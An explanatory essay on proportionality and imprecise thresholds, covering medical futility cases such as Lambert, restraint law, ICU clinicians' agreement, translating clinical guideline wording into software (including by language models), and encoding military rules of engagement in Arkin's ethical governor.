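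They would also have to decide which cases to count. For an 87-year-old woman with pneumonia and kidney failure, they could look at the last 100 patients with pneumonia, the last 100 over 85, or the last 100 with both conditions. The closer the match, the harder it is to find 100 patients. Once hospitals stop offering a treatment they consider futile, they also can no longer observe a success that would prove them wrong.

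Even an accurate figure of 1% would not settle whether to treat. Almost any dying person would take a harmless pill with a 1% chance of curing them, but many would refuse a month of painful treatment with the same chance. *Expensive care?* reports the criticism that both of Schneiderman's tests are arbitrary and depend on values. It also notes that the UK General Medical Council tells doctors they need not give futile treatment but doesn't tell them when treatment is futile.

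Others have not settled on Schneiderman's number. In the Japanese survey *Can physicians' judgments of futility be accepted by patients?*, 41% of physicians and 34% of laypeople named no threshold, and many commented that it depended on the case. Laypeople chose a threshold between 0% and 1% more often than physicians did (27.0% versus 17.9%). In emergency care for severe injuries, some doctors use much looser thresholds, such as a 90% or 95% likelihood of death, according to *The ethics of blood stewardship and quantitative futility assessments*. They may therefore call treatment futile when one patient in ten or twenty would be expected to survive.

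No percentage could have ended the dispute over treating Helga Wanglie, an elderly woman in Minneapolis. According to the Center for Practical Bioethics' *The Case of Helga Wanglie*, repeated examinations in 1990 confirmed that she was permanently unconscious and would always need a ventilator. Her doctors thought further treatment was futile. Her husband said that only God could take a life, and the family hoped for a miracle. The ventilator was futile under Schneiderman's second test because it merely preserved unconsciousness, but it kept her alive, which her family valued. In 1991 a court left her husband in charge of decisions about her care, and she died a few days later while still receiving treatment.

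Bosslet and colleagues respond to such conflicts mainly with a seven-step procedure, listed in Guideline Central's *Requests for Potentially Inappropriate Treatments In Intensive Care Units* (2015). The hospital brings in experts to continue negotiating, tells the family how the process works, gets a second medical opinion and asks an interdisciplinary committee to review the case. It then offers the family a chance to find another hospital, tells them about any outside appeal, and carries out the decision. An unstable patient may die before the process ends, so doctors who are highly certain that a treatment is outside accepted practice may refuse it after completing as many steps as time allows.

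*Defining Futile and Potentially Inappropriate Interventions*, written by Kon, Shepard and colleagues for the Society of Critical Care Medicine in 2016, argued that clinicians also needed a definition, especially when they lacked time for all seven steps. It said intensive care is generally inappropriate when there is "no reasonable expectation" that the patient will recover enough to survive outside an acute hospital, or when there is no such expectation that the patient's brain will recover enough to perceive the benefits of treatment.

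This specifies which outcomes doctors should consider, but not how unlikely an outcome must be before it is unreasonable to expect it. Kon and colleagues also accept exceptions in both directions. Treatment may be inappropriate even if the patient could survive outside hospital, and doctors may keep a woman with terminal cancer alive briefly so she can say goodbye to a daughter who is travelling to see her.

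Families do not always accept a doctor's estimate. In a study that Kon and colleagues cite, 32% of family members said they would continue life support if a doctor gave the patient less than a 1% chance of survival, and 18% would continue if the doctor said the chance was zero. Many may have been rejecting the estimate rather than choosing to prolong life whatever the odds, since 40% of the families did not believe that doctors could accurately predict a zero chance. Kon and colleagues concede that clinicians are often too pessimistic, which makes that distrust partly reasonable.

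### French law and the Lambert case

French law forbids doctors to start or continue treatment out of "unreasonable obstinacy". It allows them to withhold or stop treatment that appears useless or disproportionate, or that only keeps the patient alive artificially. If the patient cannot express a wish, the doctor in charge must first consult the care team and at least one other doctor who is neither a superior nor a subordinate. The doctor must also follow the patient's written instructions, with some exceptions, or ask the family what the patient would have wanted.

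The best-known dispute over these words concerned Vincent Lambert, a nurse who suffered severe brain damage in a road accident in 2008. He could breathe without a machine but depended on tubes for food and water. In January 2014 his doctor in Reims decided to stop the feeding. Lambert's wife supported the decision, while his parents went to court to block it. He had left no written instructions.

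The family disagreed about facts, meaning and values. Lambert's parents contested the report of experts appointed by the Conseil d'État, which found that he was in a vegetative state and that the damage was irreversible. They also disputed what counted as treatment. They regarded food and water as basic care that everyone is owed, but the court classed artificial feeding as a treatment, which doctors may stop. The question of values was whether keeping him alive in that condition was unreasonable. The court relied partly on evidence from his wife and one of his brothers that he would not have wanted to live that way, and in June 2014 it ruled the decision to stop treatment lawful.

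A year later the European Court of Human Rights held, by twelve votes to five, that stopping the feeding would not violate Lambert's right to life. The court noted that European states did not agree on the question, and it left France considerable freedom to decide. Further litigation followed, and Lambert died in July 2019 after doctors stopped the treatment.

In its 2026 ruling, the French Conseil d'État repeated the principle from the Lambert case that neither irreversible unconsciousness nor dependence on machines by itself makes continued treatment unreasonable. A guide by the regional health agency ARS Normandie explains that doctors must combine medical facts, such as whether the condition is irreversible, with non-medical ones, especially the patient's wishes. Doctors may therefore treat two patients with identical brain scans differently without either decision being wrong.

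### Restraint as a proportionate response

Clinicians sometimes use force too. In England and Wales, section 6 of the Mental Capacity Act 2005 permits a carer to restrain a person who lacks the capacity to make a particular decision, on two conditions. The carer must reasonably believe that restraint is necessary to prevent harm to the person, and the restraint must be "a proportionate response" to the likelihood and seriousness of that harm.

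The official notes on the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* (2005) give restraint a broad meaning. It includes force, the threat of force against someone who is resisting, and any restriction of movement, even if the person does not resist. The examples are pulling someone away from a road, fastening a seat belt and giving a sedative to allow treatment.

These conditions resemble the law of self-defence more than the rule on attacks, because they require force to be necessary and proportionate to the danger. Pulling a confused man out of the path of a lorry easily meets both requirements, while locking him in his room all winter because he once stepped off a kerb almost certainly does not. Sedating him each evening because he has fallen twice in a month is a less clear case. The Act requires the carer to consider how likely another fall is and how badly he might be hurt, but it gives no method for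 comparing a small chance of death with a large chance of a broken wrist.

Section 6 also does not list the man's fear or loss of freedom as a separate factor, though a carer cannot judge whether a response is proportionate without considering how it affects him. A sedated patient may also be less able to show distress, so carers can easily underestimate that harm.

### How far intensive care clinicians agree

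Surveys have measured how often intensive care staff think a patient's care has become disproportionate, and how often their colleagues agree. *Perceptions of Appropriateness of Care* (Piers, Azoulay and colleagues, 2011) reports a survey of nurses and doctors in 82 intensive care units in nine European countries and Israel, who answered questions about the patients they were treating on a single day in May 2010. Of the 1,651 who gave usable answers, 27% thought that at least one of their patients was receiving inappropriate care. The share ranged from 8% to 49% between countries.

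The clinicians in this survey most often called care inappropriate because the amount was out of proportion to the patient's prospects. They made this complaint in 65% of the situations they described, and in nine out of ten of those they thought the patient was getting too much care. Other complaints included poor-quality care and misleading information for the family.

In 69 of the units, the researchers could link answers about the same patient. Clinicians reported inappropriate care for 207 patients, but for 136 of them (66%), only one clinician reported it. For most of the other 71, at least one nurse and one doctor both reported it. Piers and colleagues conclude that these judgements are subjective and reflect each clinician's beliefs and background.

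That conclusion is plausible, but the figures reflect more than disagreement over disproportion. One clinician may report a patient because the family received inaccurate information, and a colleague on another shift may not know this. The published count also does not show how many clinicians assessed each of the 207 patients, so readers cannot use it to calculate how much agreement to expect by chance.

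*Perceptions of the appropriateness of care in California adult intensive care units* (Anstey, Adams and McGlynn, 2015) used a narrower definition: an imbalance between the treatment and the patient's expected prognosis or wishes. Its 2013 survey covered staff in 56 units. Of the 1,169 who answered the question on this, 38% identified at least one such patient. The figure was 51.1% among doctors and 35.8% among nurses. In the European survey a doctor typically looked after six patients and a nurse two, which gave doctors more chances to find one, so the difference does not prove that doctors are quicker to object.

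*Outcome in patients perceived as receiving excessive care across different ethical climates* (Benoit, Jensen and colleagues, 2018) reports a study in which clinicians in 68 European and American units assessed their patients every day for 28 days. For 181 patients, at least two clinicians thought the care was excessive, and for another 188, only one did. Only one clinician was therefore concerned in about half of these cases, even though colleagues had up to four weeks to reach the same view.

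When two clinicians did agree, the patient was more likely to fare badly. A year later, 92.4% of those patients had died, were not living at home or had a poor quality of life, compared with 55.6% of the rest. But 13 of the 171 of those patients whose outcome was known were alive, at home and without a poor quality of life. If a hospital had automatically stopped treatment whenever two clinicians agreed, some of those 13 would probably have died.

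The judgement can also affect the outcome used to test it, because doctors who think care is excessive may limit it. Benoit and colleagues rated each unit's "ethical climate", including whether nurses could speak up and whether senior doctors encouraged discussion. In units with a good climate, all 35 patients whose clinicians agreed that care was excessive had a bad outcome, compared with 61 of 71 in units with a poor climate. Those in the good units also died sooner, after a median of 5 days instead of 14, and were more likely to have written limits on their treatment. Better discussion may have helped staff identify hopeless cases, the decision to limit treatment may have made the prediction come true, or both.

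More discussion probably makes clinicians more willing to act on a shared view, though it may not make them agree. *Coaching doctors to improve ethical decision-making in adult hospitalised patients* describes a 2019 pilot in several departments of a Belgian hospital, where 32 of 258 patients prompted at least two reports of excessive treatment. Only 12 of those 32 had an order not to resuscitate them or insert a breathing tube. The researchers then planned a trial of coaching for doctors. *Conflict in intensive care units*, a 2026 review, reports that the coaching improved decisions about the goals of care but not the ethical climate.

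### What consent changes

Consent matters most when the same person bears the harm and receives the benefit, because that person can then decide how much each should count, which the term "proportionate" leaves unspecified. This is more possible in some settings than in others.

| Decision | Who bears the harm | Who benefits | Can the person harmed refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary treatment | The patient | The patient | Yes, if able to decide |
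| Research | The participant | The participant, future patients or both | Usually |
| Life support for an unconscious patient | The patient | The patient | Only through earlier wishes or a representative |
| Restraint under the 2005 Act | The person restrained | The same person | No |
| An attack in war | Civilians near the target | The attacking side | No |

When patients can decide for themselves, their answers to the same question can reasonably differ. If one woman with an aneurysm chooses surgery and another with the same prospects refuses it, each may have made the right choice for herself. But when one officer accepts 50 civilian deaths and another accepts 500, the difference does not come from the civilians' own values. A doctor can also leave "proportionate" partly undefined, describe the likely outcomes and ask the patient, whereas a commander cannot ask the residents of a block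 of flats how they weigh their lives against the military advantage.

Patients differ in whether they would want the same treatment. Kon and colleagues describe a study in which people with chronic lung disease and homeless people imagined being in a permanent coma. Of those with lung disease, 94% would not have wanted a ventilator, compared with 58% of the homeless people. A hospital that assumed everyone shared the majority's preference would be wrong about a large minority of the homeless people.

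Patients who are able to decide can refuse almost any treatment, but they usually cannot require a doctor to provide one. The 2026 French ruling concerned a 60-year-old man who had advanced liver disease and had suffered strokes. He had left written instructions asking for intensive care whatever his condition. That June, his doctors at the Pitié-Salpêtrière hospital in Paris decided to continue feeding him and treating his infections, but not to put him back on a ventilator or restart his heart if he deteriorated. His family asked the court to suspend the decision.

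The judges refused. They pointed out that French law gives patients no right to choose their treatment, and that doctors may set aside written instructions that are "manifestly inappropriate". The man had no prospect of a cure, and intensive care would have exposed him to pain and further infections. Because this was an urgent application, the judges were deciding whether the doctors had clearly acted unlawfully, not whether they would have made the same decision.

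The doctors judged the patient's instructions inappropriate because they thought the care he wanted was useless and disproportionate. How much his own view of proportion counted therefore depended on how they applied an imprecise term. His instructions would have bound them if they had considered the treatment borderline, but not if they considered it clearly excessive. His family could still argue that a few more weeks of life were worth the pain to him, and no medical test could have refuted that.

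Many intensive care patients have left no instructions, so relatives must work out what they would have wanted. The relatives may disagree, as Lambert's did, or may report their own wishes without realising it. Doctors can sometimes reduce the harm from a wrong decision by starting life support for a limited time and then reconsidering. The Paris team limited its decision to three months and planned to revise it if the man's condition changed. That makes a mistaken limit on treatment easier to correct, unless he needs the ventilator before it is corrected.

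## How clinicians read imprecise guideline wording, and how it is turned into code

Guideline panels often have to use a single verb to tell doctors to offer a treatment to most patients, but not all. England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) usually writes "offer" when the evidence is strong and "consider" when it is less certain, according to its *Writing recommendations*. Doctors and anyone who turns the recommendation into software have to work out from the verb how firmly the panel meant it. The software then applies that person's interpretation to every patient.

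### What readers make of the wording

In 2008 researchers surveyed people registered for the annual conference of the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. Participants read recommendations containing 12 terms, such as "must", "should" and "may", and rated how much obligation the guideline's writers had intended, from 0 to 100. The 445 respondents gave "must" a median of 100 and mostly agreed on it, with only 5 points between the 25th and 75th percentiles. "May" had a median of 37 and "may consider" 33. The terms in between had wide, overlapping ranges, so one reader could take "should" as strongly as another took "is indicated".

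Only 36% of those invited to take the survey replied, and only 30% of respondents provided health care. The survey is therefore evidence of how people in the field understand the words, not how doctors act on them. Guideline panels rely heavily on words in the middle of the scale. In one set of 754 recommendations, "should" was the most common modal verb, at about 74%, although the panels had graded only 18% of the recommendations as strong.

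Guideline developers and users interpret these words in broadly similar ways, with small differences. In *Obligation of guideline recommendations*, Weberschock, Dreher and colleagues asked 136 German-speaking guideline developers to rate 13 terms and compared their answers with an earlier survey of users. The developers rated *soll* ("shall") 8.7 points more binding on a 100-point scale than users did, and "cannot be recommended" 9.4 points less binding. The larger problem was that the developers disagreed among themselves about how binding "shall" and "should" were.

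*Evidence-informed language* (Griebenow, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) reports a more recent survey of how 1,081 physicians and 539 medical students in Germany, Austria and Switzerland would act on strong and weak recommendations. When the recommendation was strong, 87.3% said they would treat all eligible patients. When it was weak, 8.6% would treat all of them, 47.2% would treat selected patients and 44.1% would only consider treatment. Two randomly chosen respondents would therefore give the same answer about 77% of the time for the strong recommendation and 42% of the time for the weak one.

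The researchers also asked how many of 100 eligible patients each respondent would treat. The average was 88 for the strong recommendation and 46 for the weak one, and a quarter of respondents felt unable to give a number for the weak one. Most physicians would have treated between 30 and 80 patients on a weak recommendation. Two doctors at opposite ends of that range would disagree about at least 50 of the same 100 patients.

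Some of this variation is what the panel wanted, because a weak recommendation leaves room for patients' preferences. The survey does not show how much is intended and how much is confusion over the wording, because respondents knew nothing about the disease, the drug or the patients. It also used a convenience sample and always presented the recommendations in the same order. Griebenow and colleagues also tested the wording of evidence, where the confusion is easier to see. Some medical journals use "associated with" to signal that a result did not come from a randomised trial, but only 48.5% of respondents ranked it as weaker than "causes". By comparison, 87.3% ranked a statement that a drug "could" improve life expectancy as weaker than "causes".

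### Whether clearer wording changes decisions

Richard Grol and colleagues observed that general practitioners in the Netherlands followed vague recommendations in 36% of decisions and clear ones in 67%. Data on real decisions are more useful than a survey of intentions, but the wording may not have caused the difference. Panels tend to write vaguely where the evidence is poor or members disagree, and doctors may ignore such advice for those reasons. A later Dutch analysis of 96 recommendations supports this suspicion. Of the recommendations that doctors usually followed, 47% were based on evidence, compared with 31% of those they often did not follow. The recommendations they usually followed also fitted existing practice more often.

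*Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development* describes a randomised trial in which Paul Shekelle and colleagues gave physicians either a specific or a nonspecific guideline and asked which tests they would order for patients in written cases. Physicians with the specific version ordered more of the appropriate tests and fewer of the inappropriate ones. Those with the nonspecific version ordered fewer appropriate tests than physicians who had no guideline, so vague advice may be worse than none. Because the versions were assigned at random, the wording probably caused the difference. But the patients were fictional, and physicians who order the right tests on paper may not do so in a busy clinic.

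None of these designs shows that a clear recommendation is correct. "Operate on every aneurysm wider than 5.5 centimetres" is easy to follow, but a surgeon who followed it would operate on a frail woman in her late eighties who might prefer two quiet years at home. *Developing clinical practice guidelines* (Woolf, Schünemann and colleagues, 2012) describes how experts with different views of the mammography trials disagreed for two decades about how many deaths screening prevents at different ages. A panel could have published an exact starting age at any point during that time, and high compliance would not have shown that the age was right.

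### Sorting the problems before writing code

A doctor can act on "refer promptly" without deciding how many days "promptly" means. An encoder, who translates the guideline into software, usually has to supply a number or represent the word another way. Codish and Shiffman (2005) published a model of ambiguity and vagueness in guidelines that helps by separating problems that need different solutions. Gupta and Kastner (2021), in *The Guideline Language and Format Instrument (GLAFI)*, use several of the model's categories in a checklist for guideline authors. The table lists the main categories and a possible encoding response to each.

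| Problem | Example | What the encoder can do |
|---|---|---|
| Syntactic ambiguity: the sentence has two possible structures | "A or B and C" | Ask the panel which it meant and add brackets |
| Semantic ambiguity: a word has two meanings | "Cold" as an infection or a temperature | Choose the code for the intended meaning |
| Pragmatic ambiguity: recommendations conflict, or omit a common situation | Two different next steps for the same patient | Ask which takes priority, or mark the gap |
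| Vagueness about time, amount or probability | "Periodic", "few", "unlikely" | Agree a number or range |
| Underspecification: the text omits a detail | "Elderly", with no age | Find or request the missing detail |
| Deliberate vagueness: the panel left the matter open | "Infrequent" testing, where evidence is poor | Leave the decision to the clinician, or label any number as a consensus |

An encoder who overlooks one of these problems may resolve it by accident. Suppose a guideline recommends a scan for patients with "weight loss or back pain and age over 60". A 40-year-old with weight loss qualifies if the age limit applies only to back pain, but not if it applies to both symptoms. Most programming languages give "and" precedence over "or", so if the encoder copies the sentence without adding brackets, the program will recommend a scan for the 40-year-old, whatever the panel intended.

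Borrowing a definition from a different guideline is also a risky shortcut. Gad El-Rab (2016), in *Clinical Practice Guideline Formalization*, compares two guidelines that mention hypertension. The guideline on calcium supplements in pregnancy uses the term without detail, while the one on abortion in women with medical conditions defines it as uncontrolled blood pressure, with a systolic reading above 160 or a diastolic reading above 105. An encoder who copied those figures into the calcium guideline would be using a threshold that another panel had chosen for a different decision.

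Deliberate vagueness needs the most care, because an exact number may hide the panel's doubts. Gupta and Kastner rewrite a recommendation for "infrequent" blood glucose tests in some people with type 2 diabetes as "once- or twice-weekly", and add a note that the frequency came from consensus because the evidence was insufficient. A doctor who reads the note knows that three tests a week would not be a serious departure. If the encoder copies only the numbers, the software will flag three tests as an error. The American Academy of Pediatrics' *Developing Clinical Recommendations for Clinical Practice Guidelines* gives encoders some help by recommending that the profile attached to each recommendation include an entry for deliberate vagueness where it applies.

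Encoders also need to know when a term is clear enough to use as written. *Comprehensibility of Contraindications in German, UK and US Summaries of Product Characteristics* counts an expression as clear if all prescribers, or an overwhelming majority, would reach the same conclusion about the same patient. It assesses separately whether a machine can use the expression. "Liver disease" shows why both tests matter. A database can easily hold a code for it, but the term covers many conditions, and only some of them make a particular drug dangerous. Software that blocks the drug for every patient with the code will apply the rule consistently but often block the drug unnecessarily.

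### From narrative text to running software

HL7, which sets standards for exchanging health data, divides the encoding of guidelines into four levels in its *Clinical Practice Guidelines*. Level 1 is the narrative guideline, often a PDF. Level 2 adds flow diagrams, decision tables and descriptions of who does what. Level 3 is computable logic with standard medical codes, which different health systems can share. Level 4 is software running in a particular clinic or hospital. HL7 treats the levels as a continuum, and a team may work on several at once.

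Suppose an asthma guideline includes the sentence "Refer promptly if control is not achieved". The next table shows this sentence at each of the four levels. The numbers are invented, but anyone turning the sentence into code would need similar ones.

| Level | Form of the recommendation | Clinical choices the encoder makes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Narrative | "Refer promptly if control is not achieved" | None yet |
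| 2. Semi-structured | A flow chart: patient uses a preventer inhaler; if asthma is not controlled, refer | (1) Which patients enter the chart; (2) how long the treatment has to work; (3) whether to check inhaler technique first |
| 3. Structured | If the patient is 12 or older, has had 12 weeks of treatment and scores below 20 out of 25 on a symptom questionnaire, propose an appointment within 14 days | (4) How to measure control; (5) the cut-off; (6) how recent the score must be; (7) how soon "promptly" is |
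| 4. Executable | Software in a clinic's record system | (8) What to do if there is no score; (9) which local drug codes count as treatment; (10) whether to interrupt the doctor with an alert |

If each of the ten choices had only two reasonable options, programmers could turn the same sentence into 1,024 (2^10) different programs. Many would give the same answer for most patients, but some would not. The rule in the table would not refer a woman who wakes breathless every night after ten weeks of treatment, because she has not reached week 12, although a doctor reading the original sentence could refer her at once.

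Choice 8 affects who gets care. Patients who stop attending the clinic, or are too ill to fill in a questionnaire, have no recent score. If the software treats a missing score as good control, it will never propose a referral for them. If it treats a missing score as poor control, it may propose hundreds of referrals for people who are well and forgot the questionnaire. The encoder could also have the software prompt a nurse to phone the patient, which avoids both errors but takes staff time.

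The people who wrote the recommendation may never see some of these choices. HL7 says that the content steward, the body that maintains a computable guideline, remains responsible for its clinical scope and approval. At level 3, a steward can review the cut-off of 20 and the 14 days. But at level 4, a clinic with a six-week waiting list may change 14 days to 42 to spare its staff constant alerts. This changes the meaning of "promptly", perhaps without anyone regarding it as a clinical decision.

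### Sharp and fuzzy cut-offs

Suppose two women have both had 14 weeks of treatment. One scores 19 on the questionnaire and the other scores 20. With a cut-off of 20, the software refers only the woman who scored 19, although one bad night could have reversed their scores.

Fuzzy logic avoids this jump by letting a patient fit a description to a degree between 0 and 1. For example, an encoder could count asthma as fully uncontrolled at a score of 15 or below, fully controlled at 25, and somewhere between for other scores. For a score *x* between 15 and 25, the degree of membership in "uncontrolled" is

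μ(*x*) = (25 − *x*) / 10

The woman who scores 19 has a membership of 0.6, and the woman who scores 20 has a membership of 0.5. These numbers describe how well the word "uncontrolled" fits each woman's asthma when everyone knows her score. A membership of 0.6 does not mean there is a 60% chance that the first woman's asthma is uncontrolled.

In *Practice guidelines and clinical risk assessment models* (2011), Sepehrvand, Ghaderi Pakdel and colleagues criticise the arbitrary cut-offs in guidelines and risk scores and argue that fuzzy thinking is closer to how doctors work. *Fuzzy Logic in Clinical Practice Decision Support Systems* makes a similar argument about computerised guidelines and offers heuristics for the people who encode them.

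The method works well if the response can also vary by degree. If the longest acceptable wait is 42 days for a membership of 0 and 14 days for a membership of 1, the formula 42 − 28 × μ gives the two women waits of about 25 and 28 days, so similar patients receive similar care. But if the doctor must either refer or not, someone has to choose the membership at which to refer, and a threshold of 0.55 separates the two women just as the original cut-off did.

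Fuzzy logic also adds choices of its own, such as how to combine two conditions. Suppose the guideline requires "frequent" night waking as well, and both women meet that description to degree 0.8. One common method takes the smaller number, which gives 0.6 and 0.5. Another multiplies the two, which gives 0.48 and 0.40. If the software refers anyone at 0.5 or above, it refers both women under the first method and neither under the second. No fact about asthma determines which method is right, and most doctors would find that choice harder to check than a cut-off of 20.

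### Whether two encoders write the same logic

There is little direct evidence on how well encoders agree with each other. In 1998 Vimla Patel and colleagues compared how physicians and computer scientists at three sites encoded the same guideline in a shared format. The physicians added medical knowledge that was not in the text, while the computer scientists kept closer to the wording. Pairing them produced more consistent results, which fits the usual practice of having a clinician and an engineer encode a guideline together. The study looked closely at only a few people, so it cannot show how often encoders in general would disagree.

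Comparing two encodings line by line can be misleading, because one encoder may use a single rule where another uses three. Running both programs on the same patients is a better test, provided that the patients include difficult cases. Suppose one encoder defines uncontrolled asthma as a score below 20 after 12 weeks, and another as a score below 16 after 4 weeks. Both programs refer a patient who scores 8 after six months, and neither refers one who scores 25, so a test with only these two patients would show perfect agreement. But the programs give different results for a patient who scores 18 after 14 weeks and for one who scores 14 after six weeks.

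More recent studies have measured whether reviewers agree about a finished encoding, which is a different question. They often use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

If two reviewers each approve 90% of the rules, they would be expected to agree on 82% of them by chance (0.9² + 0.1²). An observed agreement of 91% then gives a kappa of only 0.5. Even a high kappa would not show that the reviewers would have written the same rules themselves, because people may accept a plausible cut-off without considering alternatives.

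### Language models as encoders

Encoding guidelines by hand takes a lot of work. Languages for writing executable guidelines, such as Arden Syntax and PROforma, have existed for decades (*More Reasoning Is Not Always Better*, 2026), but one project, CAREPATH, still needed experts to help write 296 formal rules (*PathWISE*, 2026). *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines* (2026) attributes much of the work to manually matching ambiguous criteria to strict logic and standard terms. Several groups have therefore used language models to do the encoding. Unlike models that apply a guideline directly to a patient, these models write rules that people can inspect before anyone uses them.

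In *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model*, Gupta, Prociuk and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 to convert NICE recommendations on pancreatic and lung cancer into executable rules. The model first listed the medical terms in the text, then the relations between them, and finally wrote 40 rules for pancreatic cancer and 56 for lung cancer. Three clinicians compared each rule with the original and judged most of them correct, with moderate to high agreement under Cohen's kappa. The model rarely invented content, and its most common error was leaving something out.

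One of the omitted words was "urgent". For suspected cancer, that can be the most important word in the recommendation, since a scan in two months may be much less useful than one next week. The reviewers' category for rules with missing information was "incomplete translation but still clinically effective". Whether a rule without "urgent" is still clinically effective depends on how long patients usually wait for a scan.

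Even a rule that leaves nothing out can leave vague terms to be interpreted later. NICE advises doctors to consider an urgent CT scan for people aged 60 or over who have weight loss and at least one of seven other features, such as back pain or new-onset diabetes. The model's rule reproduces the age limit and the list exactly. But it records weight loss only as present or absent, so whoever or whatever enters the patient's details must decide whether losing two kilograms in a year counts. In this system, the language model classified the weight loss when it processed the patient's notes. The rule also keeps the verb "consider", so a doctor who sees the program's output must still decide whether to order the scan.

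The formal language can add a further assumption. In one worked example that Gupta and colleagues gave the model, a rule offers a scan to patients with pancreatic abnormalities and "not" jaundice. In this language, "not" means that the program cannot establish that the patient has jaundice. If nobody recorded whether the patient was jaundiced, the rule applies as if a doctor had checked and found no jaundice.

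Gupta and colleagues then ran the pancreatic rules on 20 invented patients. The program's recommendations had an F1 score of 82.5%. This score combines the share of its recommendations that were correct with the share of the recommendations it should have made that it did make. The score is not the percentage of patients for whom the program recommended the right care, and it gives a missed cancer scan the same weight as an unnecessary one.

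*CPGPrompt* (Deng, Martin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to turn guidelines on headache, lower back pain and prostate cancer into decision trees. People checked each tree and found that the model sometimes miscounted how many criteria a patient had to meet, and that it handled time limits less precisely than symptoms. Such mistakes are easy to overlook because the tree still looks medically plausible. For example, if a guideline requires two of three features for a diagnosis but the tree requires all three, patients with only two will not get the diagnosis.

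When a second model followed the corrected trees, it was good at identifying patients who needed a referral, with F1 scores between 0.85 and 1.00. It was worse at choosing the exact pathway, scoring 0.77 for prostate cancer, 0.72 for back pain and 0.47 for headache. Deng and colleagues attribute the better result for prostate cancer to its measurable laboratory tests. That is plausible, though the headache guideline also had 24 possible actions, compared with 11 for prostate cancer and 7 for back pain. The researchers generated the test patients from the decision trees, so these scores mainly measure how well the model followed a tree. They could not show whether a tree misrepresented the guideline, so the study relied on the people who had checked the trees to catch such errors.

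*MedGuideX* (2026) describes a stricter approach to recommendations that are hard to encode. Its developers had a language model extract recommendations from guidelines, then discarded any that did not describe a concrete action or could not be written as a condition followed by an action. This makes sense for producing reliable code, but it probably also removes advice of the kind Woolf and colleagues suggest for close decisions, where the panel declines to make a general recommendation and asks the doctor and patient to weigh the benefits and harms together. A clinic that relied only on the remaining rules would get no guidance from the software in those cases, and its staff might not know that the original guideline included any.

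## Writing rules of engagement into software

Engineers who write rules of engagement into software have to make many of the same choices as people who encode clinical guidelines. Some write the rules as constraints and check each action or plan against them. Others build a classifier that labels a target as hostile, or give every possible outcome a numerical value and program the machine to pick the action with the best score. The published versions are research prototypes or proposals.

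### Checking each attack against constraints

The ethical governor is a program that sits between a robot's control system and its weapons. The roboticist Ronald Arkin and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology designed it with money from the US Army Research Office. They named it after the device James Watt used to regulate steam engines. *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009) describes the aim as an artificial "conscience" that applies limits from the law of war and the rules of engagement. Arkin later told Robohub that his team had developed a version for health care.

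The governor receives a proposed attack, a set of statements about the target and its surroundings, and a list of constraints. Each constraint is a prohibition or an obligation, with a condition that the program can evaluate as true or false. If *F*₁ to *F*ₘ are the conditions of the prohibitions and *O*₁ to *O*ₙ those of the obligations, the governor considers an attack further only if

(not *F*₁ and … and not *F*ₘ) and (*O*₁ or … or *O*ₙ)

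This makes holding fire the default. The robot may attack a target only if an obligation applies, even when no prohibition protects the target. But rules of engagement often permit an attack without requiring it, so soldiers can choose to hold back, as the French commander did with the shepherd. A programmer who turns such a permission into an obligation removes that choice. Communications of the ACM reports that the design also includes an override that lets a person stop an attack.

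The designers tested the governor on a simulated drone. In one test, enemy soldiers gathered in a cemetery for a funeral. The governor blocked the attack because it prohibited engaging targets near cultural landmarks, and the designers had counted cemeteries as landmarks. If they had left cemeteries out, it might have allowed the attack. The legal rule behind this prohibition protects cultural property, not soldiers who happen to be near it, and lawyers could argue about whether an ordinary cemetery qualifies. The encoded rule therefore protected more people than the written one.

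In another test, the drone found an enemy convoy between a hospital, a crowded block of flats and a parked taxi. An obligation required the drone to engage enemy convoys, so the governor searched for the weapon and release point that would do the least harm. It rejected release points that would damage the hospital or the flats, and accepted one that might kill the people in the taxi.

In this program, a table replaces the word "excessive". The table sets the most collateral damage that the drone may cause for each level of military necessity:

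| Military necessity of the target | Highest permitted collateral damage |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 or 4 | Medium |
| 5 | High |

The designers invented these values for the demonstration, but a real system would need similar ones. Someone must also decide how many deaths count as "low" and which level to assign each target. If a planner moves the convoy from level 2 to level 3, the drone is allowed to cause medium damage, although nothing about the people nearby has changed. Unlike a casualty threshold, which determines who may approve an attack, this table determines whether the attack can go ahead.

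Neither test involved judging hostile intent. The drone attacked enemy troops and vehicles because of what they were, much as soldiers may attack members of a group that their government has declared hostile. To deal with the shepherd, the governor would need a statement such as "target shows hostile intent". It could combine that statement with others, but another program or a person would have to determine whether it was true. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin lists distinguishing combatants from noncombatants and putting international law into a form machines can use among the "daunting problems remaining".

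Arkin still expects robots to behave better than soldiers eventually. He cites a 2006 US Army survey in which about 10% of soldiers and marines in Iraq reported mistreating noncombatants, by hitting them or needlessly damaging property. He argues that robots feel no anger and need not suffer from the "scenario fulfillment" that may have misled the crew of USS Vincennes. They also do not have to protect themselves, so they can wait when a target's identity is uncertain.

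The argument about waiting is the most convincing, because it holds even if the robot's sensors are no better than a soldier's eyes. It is weaker when the robot is protecting people, since they may die while it waits. The comparison with the Vincennes is less persuasive, because the governor only checks the statements it receives. If the sensor software had reported an attacking F-14, as the crew did, a prohibition on attacking airliners would not have stopped the missiles.

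### Checking a mission before it starts

Researchers at the US Naval Postgraduate School and their industry partners check a robot's plan before the robot sets out. *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework* (Brutzman, Blais and colleagues, 2022) represents a mission as a graph of goals, such as searching an area and then taking a sample. The next step can differ depending on whether the robot achieves a goal, fails for good, or detects that it is about to break a constraint. A planner can add a constraint that requires the robot to consult a human commander before using lethal force.

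The plan uses terms from an ontology, a formal vocabulary that defines missions, vehicles, goals and constraints and how they relate. A reasoning program can then prove that the vehicles are capable of achieving their goals and that no possible run of the mission breaks a constraint. This is a stronger result than a simulation can give, since a simulation covers only the runs someone has tried.

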